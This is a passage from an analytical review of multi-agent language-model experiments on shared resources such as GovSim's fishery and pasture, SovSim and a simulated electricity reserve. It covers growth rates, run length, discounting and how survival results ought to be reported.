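Slower growth makes overfishing more tempting for a single fisher. On the doubling lake, a fisher who takes everything the other four leave gets 60 tons, equal to six months of fair shares. At g = 1.1, the fair share is only 1.8 tons a month, and doing the same yields 93 tons, or 51 months' worth.

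GovSim hides the final month, which stops cooperation from unraveling backward from it, but agents may still expect the run to end soon. Suppose a fisher cares only about its own total catch, and the others will keep taking fair shares as long as there are fish. The fisher can then expect to catch more by preserving the lake than by emptying it at once if the chance of the run stopping after any given month is below one in six on the doubling lake, or below one in 51 at g = 1.1. A fisher who expected about a year of fishing, with a one in twelve chance of stopping each month, would do best to preserve the doubling lake but empty the slower-growing one. GovSim describes the run only as lasting "many months", so each model has to guess how likely it is to stop.

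In *The agents, they just want to talk*, snats ran an informal test in which five agents shared a pool of tokens (units of text they could still produce). The first agent to notice the pool rushed to claim the tokens, even though snats had told the agents that more would arrive at an unstated time.

When the ending is known, even a perfectly coordinated group should empty the lake in the final month, because fish left in the water are worth nothing afterwards. Over twelve months, this raises the best possible catch from 600 to 650 tons on the doubling lake. At g = 1.1, the best possible catch rises from 109 to 200 tons, half of it caught in the last month. The final haul matters less in longer runs, and over 120 months on the doubling lake it adds less than 1% to the total.

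A final haul of this kind doesn't lower GovSim's survival score. Piatti and colleagues define survival time as the longest period for which the stock stays above 5 tons, so groups that emptied the lake in month one scored 1. A group that empties it in month twelve scores 12, the full mark. The fishers with seven-month-old counts would also score 12, because their lake held 7 tons at the start of month twelve and collapsed only by the end of it.

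Even without a last round, a sole owner can make more money by selling every fish and investing the proceeds than by keeping the lake. The mathematician Colin Clark analyzed this case in 1973. It arises when the stock grows more slowly than the discount rate, the rate at which the owner marks down future income. Under GovSim's rule, an owner can sell 100 tons now and invest the money at a monthly interest rate i, or sell K(1 − 1/g) tons every month forever. Keeping the lake is worth more only if g − 1 is greater than i. A lake that grows by 10% a month is worth keeping if money earns 5% a month elsewhere, but not if it earns 15%.

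Later economists narrowed Clark's result. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, considered owners whose benefit doesn't rise in proportion to the harvest. They found that a high interest rate then made extinction optimal only if the stock was already small. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, objected to a related claim that society might rightly let slow-growing species die out. He found that the claim rested on special assumptions about harvesting that contradict one of Gordon's postulates, and that with the postulate restored even a very slow-growing species should survive. In GovSim, every ton earns the same amount and costs nothing to catch, so neither result offers the stock much protection.

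A minimum viable stock has the opposite effect. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that if a species can't survive below some positive level, a sole owner who starts with a small enough stock does best to harvest all of it, whatever the discount rate. In GovSim that level is 5 tons, but the fish still double when the stock is just above it, so a patient owner with 6 tons would gain by waiting.

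To (2026), in *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis*, examined stocks that reproduce poorly once they fall below a tipping point. The best policy can be to cut harvests until the stock recovers if it is just below that point, but if it is far below, the cuts may have to last so long that it is better to accept the depleted stock. A low stock at the end of a run may therefore be what a far-sighted owner would have chosen. Researchers need to work out the best policy for their own settings before they call a low stock a failure.

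### What a run should report

The most useful figure to add to a survival rate would be the length of the run in doubling times. A run on the g = 1.1 lake would have to last 87 months to cover twelve doubling times, the number that GovSim's original lake gets. Piatti and colleagues estimated in April 2024 that one twelve-month run cost about $5 with GPT-4o and $30 with GPT-4. At those prices, a single 87-month run would have cost roughly $36 or $218.

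A simpler option is to report where the stock was heading when the run stopped. On the slow lake with a 10% excess, 79 tons remain after a year, but the fishers are taking 10 tons a month from a stock that can sustain only 7.1, so they are overfishing by 40%. The stock will last another 13 months. Extending a straight line from the last few months would put that at about two years, because it ignores the fact that the losses grow every month. The ratio of the latest catch to the current sustainable harvest is a better warning than the stock or its slope.

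GPT-4o's average survival of 9.3 months combines eight runs that reached month twelve with seven that collapsed after about 6 months on average. The eight might have lasted longer, so 9.3 months is a minimum. Researchers could list those eight as censored, with each one's final stock and catch, and describe the seven collapsed runs separately.

Researchers should also check that their settings allow both survival and collapse. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes a simulation in which four agents draw on a shared buffer of materials for eight periods, and the rules remove all four if the buffer is still at zero after restocking. This can't happen, because the buffer refills by at least a tenth of the gap to its capacity of 300, so an empty buffer always returns to at least 30 units. Agents also receive everything they request, up to 36 units each, even when the buffer is short.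 The paper acknowledges that the collapse condition never takes effect, but anyone who read only the survival rate would see perfect sustainability, whatever the agents did.

The remaining step is to repeat the experiment at several growth rates while holding the other settings fixed, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did with their energy reserve. Changing growth and run length together makes the results harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people and of language models harvested apples that regrow. The researchers then made the run four times as long, 1,000 steps, and slowed the regrowth. The number of doubling times in the longer run depends on how much they slowed the regrowth. People coped well with the new version under almost all conditions. The researchers did not test the language models on it because their groups had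 used up the apples within 250 steps at the faster rate.

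## Later runs of the fishery and pasture with newer models

Groups of language models still exhaust GovSim's resources in 2026, but model size is now a weaker predictor of which groups do. Some small models now sustain the resource, while a mid-sized model released in February 2026 exhausted the pasture in under three months on average. Another model emptied the lake in the first month but sustained a similar shared resource for twelve rounds under different payoffs and catch limits. The studies below mostly use small or inexpensive models, and none includes the largest models of late 2026.

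### Repeating the fishery

Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could sustain the resource. Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery and agreed, because each model they reused from the original study passed or failed as it had before. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 lasted twelve months in every run and caught 119 of a possible 120 tons per fisher. Its success fits the original claim, since it has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

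Silverio et al. came to the opposite conclusion using small open models such as Phi-4. The best example was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It reached a sustainable equilibrium, whereas in 2024 Qwen-110B, nearly eight times its size, had kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing in only two of five runs.

Curvo and colleagues also tested the universalization sentence, which gives the fishers each month's safe limit.

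| Model | Average survival, months | With the safe limit in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |

The sentence completely prevented failure in four of the nine models that had been failing. The two Llama-2 models emptied the lake even when told the safe limit.

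Some of the catches in the paper are too high to be right. Llama-2-7B's five fishers are reported to have lasted one month and averaged 30 tons each, which would be 150 tons from a lake that holds 100. The large differences in survival are more trustworthy than the small ones.

Groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini fishers did worse when they included more GPT-4o-mini fishers. In groups with one GPT-4o-mini fisher and four DeepSeek-V3 fishers, the GPT-4o-mini fisher took too much in the first month, then cut back after the others objected. Those groups lasted all twelve months. With two GPT-4o-mini fishers, one run survived and the others collapsed after three and four months. With three or four, the fishery collapsed almost at once.

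An agreement reached after a bad first month can still empty the lake if the quota is too high. Suppose one fisher takes 20 tons, the other four take 10 each, and all five then agree on 10. That quota is sustainable when the lake is full, but the lake holds only 80 tons in month two, so a safe share is now 8. If the fishers keep to 10, the stock falls to 60 tons in month three and 20 in month four, when they finish it. This would fit the 3.7 months that Curvo and colleagues report for a group of one GPT-4o-mini fisher and four GPT-4-turbo fishers. The DeepSeek-V3 fishers avoided this collapse by taking less than usual when the stock was low.

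### The pasture without conversation

In *Theory of Scene* (2026), Yuan, Fang and colleagues ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from February 2026. They played 50 games in each of the three scenarios, ten times as many as Piatti and colleagues, and kept the doubling rule and the twelve rounds. They removed the conversations, but the agents could still see the stock and everyone's earlier harvests. They also switched off the model's "thinking" mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering.

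When the model was given a simple prompt to reason about the situation and take the most useful action, the lake lasted 5.6 months on average, the pasture 2.6 and the river 1.4. The collapse seen in 2024 therefore still occurs in a recent model. The gap between the scenarios also remains, and with 50 games per scenario, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A lack of conversation can't explain the losses in the first month, because the agents wouldn't have talked by then anyway. Yuan and colleagues found a mistake in the opening harvests on the pasture. Some agents calculated that if they left half of the grass, it would grow back to full capacity, so each asked for the other half. The calculation is correct for a lone shepherd, but two agents who reason this way use up all the grass. Under some prompts that told the agents to predict one another, agents expected heavy grazing and tried to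 take grass before the others did.

Survival depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Yuan and colleagues compared seven ways of telling the same model how to reason, and average survival ranged from 3.5 to 11.9 months on the lake and from 1 to 10.1 months on the river. Their own prompt, which did best, has each agent decide whether everyone is drawing on the same resource and whether the group must divide it, but doesn't state a safe harvest. Without the question about who uses the resource, agents tended to divide the whole stock among themselves instead of the half they could safely take, and average survival across the three scenarios fell from 85% of the twelve months to 58%.

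A model that needs such a prompt can do the arithmetic but doesn't reliably apply it to a group. This failing is narrower than the inability to look ahead that Piatti and colleagues proposed.

### One model, several commons

Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the fishery, called "trash", in which housemates must remove a harmful stock that keeps growing, at some personal sacrifice. The researchers describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet eight of the eleven models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, lasted twelve months in every run. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did as fishers.

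Curvo and colleagues compare this to loss aversion, the human tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possible explanation is that an agent prone to naming large numbers does damage on the lake but may just do more cleaning in the house.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) kept the doubling rule and the twelve rounds but changed much else. In its simulation, SovSim, four equal agents share a pool of up to $120 and lose it if less than $12 remains after a harvest. The agents can't talk to each other, each can take at most $30 a round, and the prompt includes the number of rounds left.

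Five of the six models in Borah's main comparison kept the pool going in all five runs: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o3. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in two. SovSim rewards restraint more than GovSim does, so the large apparent improvement on 2024 may not be due entirely to the models. In SovSim, each $3 taken earns an agent one point, and every agent also earns a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. An agent that takes another $3 therefore gains 1 point and loses 0.75, a net gain of only a quarter of a point in that round. A group would earn the most by taking nothing. GovSim's fishers earn nothing for the fish they leave behind, except through later catches.

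Knowing in advance when the run ends also matters. Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned 920 points in every run. The simplest way to reach that total is for each agent to take $15 for eleven rounds and $30 in the twelfth, which empties the pool. If that is what happened, the 100% survival rate counts pools that were empty at the end as having survived.

Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" has the same payoffs and the same $30 limit as the others but chooses last, after seeing what they took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. GPT-5's groups survived every run with a boss but lasted only 3.8 rounds with a king. GPT-4o's groups survived every run with either, but their survival rate fell to 60% when the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

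GPT-4o-mini appears in both Curvo and colleagues' work and Borah's, so its results separate the effect of the test from that of the model.

| Setting for GPT-4o-mini, twelve rounds | Average survival, rounds |
|---|---|
| Lake | 1 |
| Lake, instructions in Japanese | 1 |
| Lake, safe limit in the prompt | 12 |
| Trash in a shared house | 12 |
| SovSim, four equal agents | 12 |
| SovSim, one agent is a boss | 4.4 |
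| SovSim, one agent is a king | 1 |

These results span nearly the whole possible range, even though none of them involved a newer model, slower growth or a longer run. A good score on one version of the commons is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another. GPT-4o-mini also chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test based on the king's game, but its groups lost the pool in the first round when they played the game itself.

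### How many must hold back

In the simulations described so far, a handful of agents shared each resource, but *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to 256. Before the game, each model wrote a strategy in plain English and translated it into a short program, which then chose the harvest in each of 20 rounds. The programs received the stock and the number of others that had held back in the previous round.

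The growth rule makes it possible to calculate how much restraint the group needs. The stock, S, starts at its capacity, K. In a group of n players, one who holds back takes S/2n, and one who doesn't takes twice as much, S/n. If a share c of the players hold back, the group leaves cS/2. The amount left, L, then grows by

2L(1 − L/K).

This is logistic growth with r = 2, so the maximum sustainable yield is half the capacity, the same as on GovSim's lake.

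When little is left, the term in brackets is close to 1 and L roughly triples. The next stock is then about 3 × cS/2, or 1.5cS, which is larger than S only if c is more than 2/3. At higher stocks the term in brackets is smaller, so L grows by a smaller factor. If two thirds of the players or fewer hold back, the stock therefore shrinks every round towards zero. If more than two thirds do, it settles at (3c − 2)/c² of capacity, which is 44% when three players in four hold back and 100% when they all do. If nobody holds back, c is 0 and the stock is gone after one round.

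With 60% of the players holding back, the stock eventually collapses, but a short run may not show it. After twelve rounds, 11% of capacity remains, and the stock falls below GovSim's 5% threshold only after round 19.

Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies. Some prompts asked for a selfish strategy or used a similar word, and others asked for a prosocial one. The researchers scored each group from 0%, for taking everything in the first round (a total harvest of one full stock), to 100%, for holding back until the last round and then taking everything (a total of 10.5 full stocks).

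Claude's and GPT's prosocial strategies scored well together in groups of every size. Gemini's did well in groups of four, even alongside its selfish strategies, but reached only about 50% in groups of 64 that were entirely prosocial. Wording again had odd effects in this game, as strategies that the models wrote when told to be "collective" resembled the selfish ones more than they resembled those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

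The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. After 2,000 generations, populations that played in groups of four scored 91%, and 56% of their users still chose prosocial instructions. Populations that played in groups of 64 scored 15%, and 19% of their users chose prosocial instructions. These scores correspond to harvests of about 9.6 and 2.4 full stocks.

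Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to group selection, since small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators and then outperform the rest. The two-thirds threshold also favors small groups if half of all players hold back and groups form at random. A group of four then has the three it needs 31% of the time, while a group of 64 has the 43 it needs less than 1% of the time.

The players couldn't talk, make rules or punish anyone, and each program stayed fixed during a game. So the low scores in large groups apply to a commons without institutions, close to the open pasture Hardin described.

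### What twelve good months are worth

The most common failure in 2024 was taking everything in the first month. A model that now survives twelve months at g = 2 at least avoids this, but it is much less certain how long it would keep surviving, as Yuan and colleagues found when they ran their game for 120 rounds with their best prompt.

On the lake, the fish lasted until the final rounds, when the agents no longer gained by saving them. But half of the pasture runs had ended by round 12, and half of the river runs by round 28. The agents took almost exactly the sustainable half of the stock in ordinary rounds, so gradual overuse did not cause these collapses. They happened when the agents, in a single round, divided the whole stock by five instead of half of it, which left nothing to regrow.

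A constant risk of such a slip would explain these figures well. If half of the pasture runs end by round 12, the risk is about 5.6% a round, and for the river it is about 2.4%. At those rates, the pasture should last 74% of a twelve-round game on average and the river 88%. Yuan and colleagues measured 72% for the pasture and 84.5% for the river.

A full stock harvested at exactly the right level can still collapse in the next round. Such slips can't be predicted from the stock and catch in the last month, and only more rounds can show how often they happen. This differs from a censored run, in which the stock is already declining when the experiment stops.

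Researchers often say that a model sustains the resource after five perfect runs of twelve months, or 60 rounds. Even if every round is an independent trial, 60 rounds without a collapse can't rule out a collapse risk of 4.9% a round at the usual 95% confidence level. A group with that risk would get through 120 rounds about once in 400 attempts. If the runs are near copies of one another, they provide even less evidence.

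The right answer under the doubling rule, to take half, is also unusually simple. A model could learn that habit without learning to work out a sustainable harvest. At g = 1.1, a group that took half of the lake every month would bring it below 5 tons within six months. Mistakes would also take longer to repair. With 20 tons left, the fishers would have to wait 17 months for a full lake, instead of three at g = 2.

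## An energy reserve whose growth rate was varied over 24 rounds

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the growth rate of a shared electricity reserve, whereas the GovSim studies all use a stock that doubles. In their main comparison, they kept the instructions, the demand for electricity and the starting stock the same. Each run lasted 24 rounds, twice as long as GovSim's.

### Days and nights

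Four agents play households that both produce and use electricity. By day, each has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which it can store in its own battery or contribute to the reserve. At night, each needs 10 kWh but can reduce this by up to 3 kWh by switching things off. The program covers the rest from the agent's battery and then from the reserve, up to the amount the agent has requested. Anything still missing comes from the utility grid at a high price, which the researchers call fallback energy. If the requests total more than the reserve holds, every agent receives the same fraction of its request.

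An agent that stores its whole surplus and switches nothing off is 2.75 kWh short each night, so the group needs 11 kWh a round from the reserve. The exception is the first night, when the group is only 1 kWh short because each battery starts with 2.5 kWh.

The reserve starts with 30 kWh and a capacity of 60 kWh. It grows each day by the logistic rule, fastest when it is half full. Its capacity shrinks slightly with every kWh that passes through the reserve, shrinks further whenever the reserve ends a night less than 30% full, and recovers slowly when use is light.

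Each agent is told to keep its own electricity running, but not how long the run will last. It sees its own meters, the reserve's level and condition, and the inflow expected that day, but has no record of earlier rounds. Because the agents can't talk or see what the others take, they could not form an institution no matter how many rounds they played.

### Demand compared with growth

The researchers describe each condition by its demand-to-yield ratio, which is the group's total demand on the reserve divided by the most the reserve can regrow in a round. That maximum is rK/4, or 9.17 kWh when K = 60 and r = 0.611, so a demand of 11 kWh gives a ratio of 1.2.

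A ratio above 1 means that the group can't meet its full demand forever, but it doesn't make depletion inevitable. At a ratio of 1.2, the agents could keep the reserve half full by using 1.83 kWh a night less than their combined demand. Each agent would have to cut less than half a kWh, and each can switch off 3 kWh.

The main outcome is the reserve gap, which measures how far the stock falls below its most productive level, half of current capacity. A reserve that ends the night with 15 kWh when half capacity is 30 kWh has a gap of 0.5 for that round. The run's score is the average gap across its rounds, where 0 means the stock never ended a night below half capacity and 1 would mean it ended every night empty.

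They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with four copies of one model in each group and ten runs per condition.

| Ratio | Growth rate r | Demand, kWh per round | Peak growth, kWh per round | Gap, GPT | Gap, Gemini | Gap, Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.917 | 11.0 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.733 | 11.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.667 | 11.0 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
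| 1.2 | 0.611 | 11.0 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| 1.2, fast renewal | 0.900 | 16.2 | 13.50 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 |

All three models kept the reserve productive when it could regrow as much as they needed, and all three ran it down when it couldn't. For each model, every run at 1.1 or 1.2 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. If the ratio made no difference, two sets of ten runs would separate this completely by chance once in 184,756 times. However, Grok's ten runs at 1.1 were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so they provide little more evidence than a single run.

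The results at 0.8 and 1.0 aren't evidence of restraint. The published equations also give a gap of zero in both conditions for agents that store all their surplus, switch nothing off and draw whatever they still need without considering the reserve. These controls do show that the instructions don't lead agents to drain a reserve that can meet their needs.

### If the run had stopped after twelve rounds

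At a ratio of 1.2, the average stock fell below half capacity between rounds 5 and 7, depending on the model, but this did not affect the electricity supply until much later.

| At a ratio of 1.2 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average request in rounds 1–12, relative to peak growth | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.11 |
| Runs in which the reserve emptied (of 10) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
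| Average round in which it first emptied | 19.8 | 17.0 | 14.3 |
| Fallback energy per run, kWh | 16.8 | 39.7 | 28.4 |

Here "emptied" means the reserve ended a night with 0.5 kWh or less. Between 93% and 99% of the fallback energy was used in rounds 13 to 24. Even Gemini's groups, which used the most, needed at most about 2.6 kWh of it in the first twelve rounds, out of a total demand of 480 kWh.

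A twelve-round experiment would therefore have found that the agents kept their lights on, and probably that they sustained the reserve as well. Curvo and colleagues pass a model on GovSim's fishery if the stock stays above zero for all twelve months, and most of these 30 runs would probably have passed by that rule. Over the full 24 rounds, however, 29 of them emptied the reserve.

The decline is easy to miss. Agents who always draw what they need still have about 30 kWh after five rounds, because the reserve regrows almost as much as they take. After round 12, 11 kWh is left. They still receive everything they ask for in round 13, and the reserve runs out in round 14. Their gap averages 0.18 over the first twelve rounds and 0.58 over all 24. A researcher who measured the gap as well as survival would have seen a problem at round 12 but underestimated it.

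Measuring the run's length in doubling times would not have given enough warning here. A nearly empty reserve with r = 0.611 doubles in about one and a half rounds, so twelve rounds cover about eight doubling times. On GovSim's lake, a group that took 20% more than a full lake can sustain would have lost the fish in three doubling times. The difference arises because an overused resource collapses more slowly under logistic growth.

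A shorter run would also have changed which behavior was best. Agents who draw freely lose no service for 13 rounds, while agents who save have to switch something off almost every night. In a run of 13 rounds or fewer, drawing freely would have been best for the whole group, at least if nobody needed the reserve afterwards. Over 24 rounds, the group loses about 112 kWh of service if agents draw freely, compared with roughly 42 kWh if they save from the second round on.

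Even 24 rounds are too few to show whether the reserve lasts when demand exactly equals peak growth. Drawing 11 kWh a night wears down the reserve's capacity, and so its peak growth. If agents kept drawing whatever they needed, the stock would fall below half capacity in round 26, two rounds after the run stops, and the reserve would empty around round 50. The calculated loss of capacity by round 24 is 1.5 kWh, in line with the 1.5 and 1.6 kWh that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report for GPT and Grok. If these two models were drawing freely, their gap of zero comes from a run that ended too early to show the collapse.

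### Fast growth with higher demand

The fast-renewal condition, in the last row of the results, shows that depletion does not require slow growth, although the first four rows alone might suggest that it does. The researchers raised r to 0.90, almost the rate in the abundant condition, and raised demand to 16.2 kWh to keep the ratio at 1.2. All three models depleted the reserve, and by more than they had with slow growth.

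In this experiment, the ratio largely determines whether the reserve lasts, and the growth rate affects how soon it fails. Agents who always draw what they need would empty the fast reserve in round 10 and the slow one in round 14, which is about nine and a half doubling times in both cases. Demand had increased along with the growth rate, so faster growth didn't save the group.

The result also limits what the main comparison can show about growth. Like fishers who need a fixed catch, these agents run short when growth slows, so it is hard to judge a resource's prospects from how fast it grows without knowing how much its users need.

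### What a planner would do, and what selfish agents would do

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to find out whether the depletion was avoidable. Both deduct one point for each kWh of fallback energy and half a point for each kWh switched off, and neither gives credit for the reserve.

In the first benchmark, a social planner chooses one policy for all four agents to minimize the group's total losses. In the second, called open access, each agent minimizes only its own losses, given what the others do. The open-access solution is an approximate equilibrium, meaning the researchers' search found no policy change that would benefit an agent by more than a small tolerance.

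Both calculations need a discount factor, γ, which the agents never see. It is the weight of a loss in the next round relative to the same loss now. At γ = 0.95, a loss 13 rounds away counts for 51% of its full value, and at γ = 0.90 it counts for 25%.

At 0.95, both the planner and the selfish agents preserve the reserve in every condition. At 0.90, the selfish agents still preserve it when the ratio is 1.0 or lower, but they deplete it in both of the slow conditions where demand exceeds peak growth, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582.

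At a ratio of 1.2, a rough calculation that ignores wear shows why selfish agents might preserve a shared reserve. If three agents draw everything they need, the fourth can still hold the stock at half capacity by switching off 1.83 kWh a night, which loses it 0.92 points a round. If it doesn't, it loses nothing for 13 rounds and then 2.75 points a round in fallback. The fourth agent therefore gains by saving the reserve alone if γ¹³ × 2.75 is greater than 0.92, which requires a γ above about 0.92. In the researchers' own calculations, the open-access gap at this ratio falls from 0.326 at γ = 0.92 to zero at γ = 0.94.

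The planner's result is good evidence that the group could have done better, since each agent could easily have given up half a kWh. The open-access result is less certain, because both benchmarks include only policies in which an agent contributes, switches off and requests the same fractions in every round. An agent therefore can't plan to draw freely now and switch things off once the reserve is empty.

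The real agents seem to have covered most of the shortage by switching off flexible demand. Once the reserve is empty, it no longer regrows, and the group is 11 kWh short every night. Over the ten or so rounds that remained for Grok's groups, this adds up to more than 100 kWh, but they used only about 28 kWh of fallback.

The penalty for switching off is half that for fallback, so an empty reserve is less bad for an agent than the benchmark assumes. With the option to switch off, the fourth agent in the example would gain by saving alone only if its γ were at least about 0.97, rather than 0.92. An agent with γ = 0.95 would then do best to draw freely if it expected the others to do so, although all four would be better off if they all saved. The researchers conclude that self-interest alone didn't cause the depletion, because their selfish agents preserve the reserve at γ = 0.95, but selfish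 agents that could switch off might not have preserved it.

### Were the agents impatient?

At 1.1 and 1.2, the gaps of all three models match those of selfish agents with a γ between about 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore describe the groups as "impatient optimisers". They call the pattern an operational horizon mismatch, in which the agents protect today's service at the expense of their own service later. They intend this as a description of how the reserve declined, not as a measurement of anything inside the models. They name three other possible causes, which they can't tell apart with this experiment: limited planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve renews itself, and failure to coordinate.

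The discount-factor explanation fairly describes the main comparison, but it doesn't carry over to the fast-renewal condition. There, selfish agents with a γ of 0.90 have a gap of only 0.193, while the models have gaps of 0.630 to 0.717. The explanation would hold only if all three models became much more impatient when the reserve grew faster. For Grok, a much simpler account fits all three shortages.

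| Condition | Grok's gap | Gap if agents always draw what they need | Gap for selfish agents, γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| 1.2 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| 1.2, fast renewal | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.193 |

The middle column comes from the published equations, assuming that the batteries in the fast-renewal condition start with the usual charge. It equals the benchmark to three decimal places in the first two rows, presumably because the best policy for selfish agents at 0.90 is to draw everything they need. A close match with the benchmark in those rows therefore doesn't show whether an agent gives the future little weight or ignores it. Grok's early requests, at 1.11 times peak growth, are also exactly what the habit produces.

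The other two models were more restrained. GPT's groups requested about 9.5 kWh a night in the first half of the run, less than the habit's 10.2. Gemini's requested 13.6. The rules limit a request to what the agent still needs after using its battery, so a group could request more than 11 kWh in total only if its agents hadn't stored all of their surplus. They probably gave some of it to the reserve by day and drew it back at night, so their requests overstate their net use of the reserve.

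Outside this experiment, the evidence that language models are impatient is weak. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire that offers a smaller sum soon or a larger one later. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than people's, so they were more willing to wait. The researchers also asked 30 models to choose an investment that would pay off before a stated deadline, and GPT-5.4 Mini was among the few that did so at least 95% of the time. They warn that these preferences shift from one context to another, and choosing between two sums of money is very different from managing a battery. But GPT can take a time limit into account, so its groups must have depleted the reserve for some other reason.

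The reserve had no stated time limit, so a discount factor that looks like impatience could instead reflect a reasonable guess that the experiment would be short. An agent that cares equally about every round, but thinks there is a one in ten chance of the run stopping after each, should behave as if γ were 0.90. It would expect about ten rounds, compared with about twenty if γ were 0.95.

### What the agents knew about renewal

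The instructions also wrongly say that there is "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". This is true only above half capacity, because below that level inflow falls as the reserve empties. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve regrows about 9 kWh a day when it holds 30, 7 when it holds 15 and 3 when it holds 6. An agent that believed the instructions could reasonably expect a low reserve to refill faster.

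The instructions do warn that drawing the reserve down heavily lowers its future capacity, but this did less damage than the fall in growth. By the end of the runs at 1.2, the reserve had lost 5 to 7 kWh of its 60 kWh capacity, while its daily growth had fallen from about 9 kWh to almost nothing.

The agents saw each day's expected inflow but no earlier figures. An agent in round 12 could read that 7 kWh was due without knowing that it had been 9 kWh a few rounds before. The trial-and-error learning that Ostrom described requires memory of earlier trials, so a longer run did not give these agents more experience to learn from.

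A misunderstanding of renewal would also explain why no group is reported to have revived its reserve. An empty reserve stays empty until someone adds energy to it. If each of the four agents had contributed 1 kWh on one day and the group had then drawn nothing, the reserve would have been more than half full five rounds later. By that stage the agents were already covering most of their shortage by switching things off, so they would have had to give up only a little more. But all four would have had to hold back together, and they had no way to arrange that.

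How well language models reason about stocks and flows in general is an open question. The 2026 abstract of *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams* describes the evidence on how well they solve the core problems of system dynamics, the field that studies such systems, as very limited.

The researchers repeated the runs at a ratio of 1.2 with a higher setting for reasoning effort. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, so much of its depletion seems to come from too little reasoning, despite the misleading description. GPT's gap went from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but neither change was statistically significant. Even Gemini's average stock still fell below half capacity.

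*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gives a method for separating some of these causes. It fits a statistical model to the choices of three language models in three games, one of them a common-pool resource with a collapse threshold. The statistical model has separate terms for discounting later rounds, for the chance that an agent looks only one round ahead, and for the weight the agent gives to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment.

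All three language models valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own in questionnaires but gave them almost no weight in the games. This mismatch persisted in the final round, when there was no future to plan for, so shortsightedness can't be the whole explanation. Agents that drain a shared reserve might likewise foresee the shortage but give little weight to their neighbors' share of it.

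Abels and colleagues caution that fitting everything together isn't guaranteed to uniquely separate what an agent wants from how well it decides. They made the task easier by giving each language model 500 different situations, disclosing the partner's strategy and limiting play to at most five rounds. The energy experiment has only one set of instructions and five combinations of growth and demand, which is too little variation to identify so many causes. A more direct test would change one thing at a time, by stating the growth rule correctly, showing the agents the reserve's past levels, or telling them that at least 24 rounds lie ahead. If stating the correct growth rule were enough on its own to make GPT and Grok save, there would be little reason to call them impatient.

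## Fisheries with punishment, shared norms and elected leaders

The households in the energy experiment had no way to make rules. GovSim's fishers could agree on a quota but had no formal penalty for breaking it. Three other experiments give agents more ways to govern themselves. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let villagers punish one another and vote on a shared fishing policy. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) add elected leaders to GovSim and call the result AgentElect. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) give fishers a written code of conduct and let them report each other, which can lead to a ban.

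These experiments can show how long rules take to form only when the agents make the rules themselves. The table separates rules the agents make from rules the researchers' program applies from the first round.

| | Village with voting | AgentElect | Fishery with reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Logistic, r = 0.2 or 0.6 | Random multiplier, 1.0 to 3.0 | Logistic, r = 0.3 |
| Capacity | 300 fish | 100 tons | 3,000 fish |
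| Agents | 10 | 8 or 20 | 4 to 20 |
| Maximum run length | 50 rounds | 6 rounds | 15 rounds, the first for talk only |
| Supplied from the start | Punishment, a policy vote every round | Leaders' agendas, an election every round, discussion | Written code, reports, bans, stock warnings |
| Left to the agents | What the policy says, whom to punish | Quotas and other agreements | Promises in messages, whom to report |

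### A village that votes on its fishing effort

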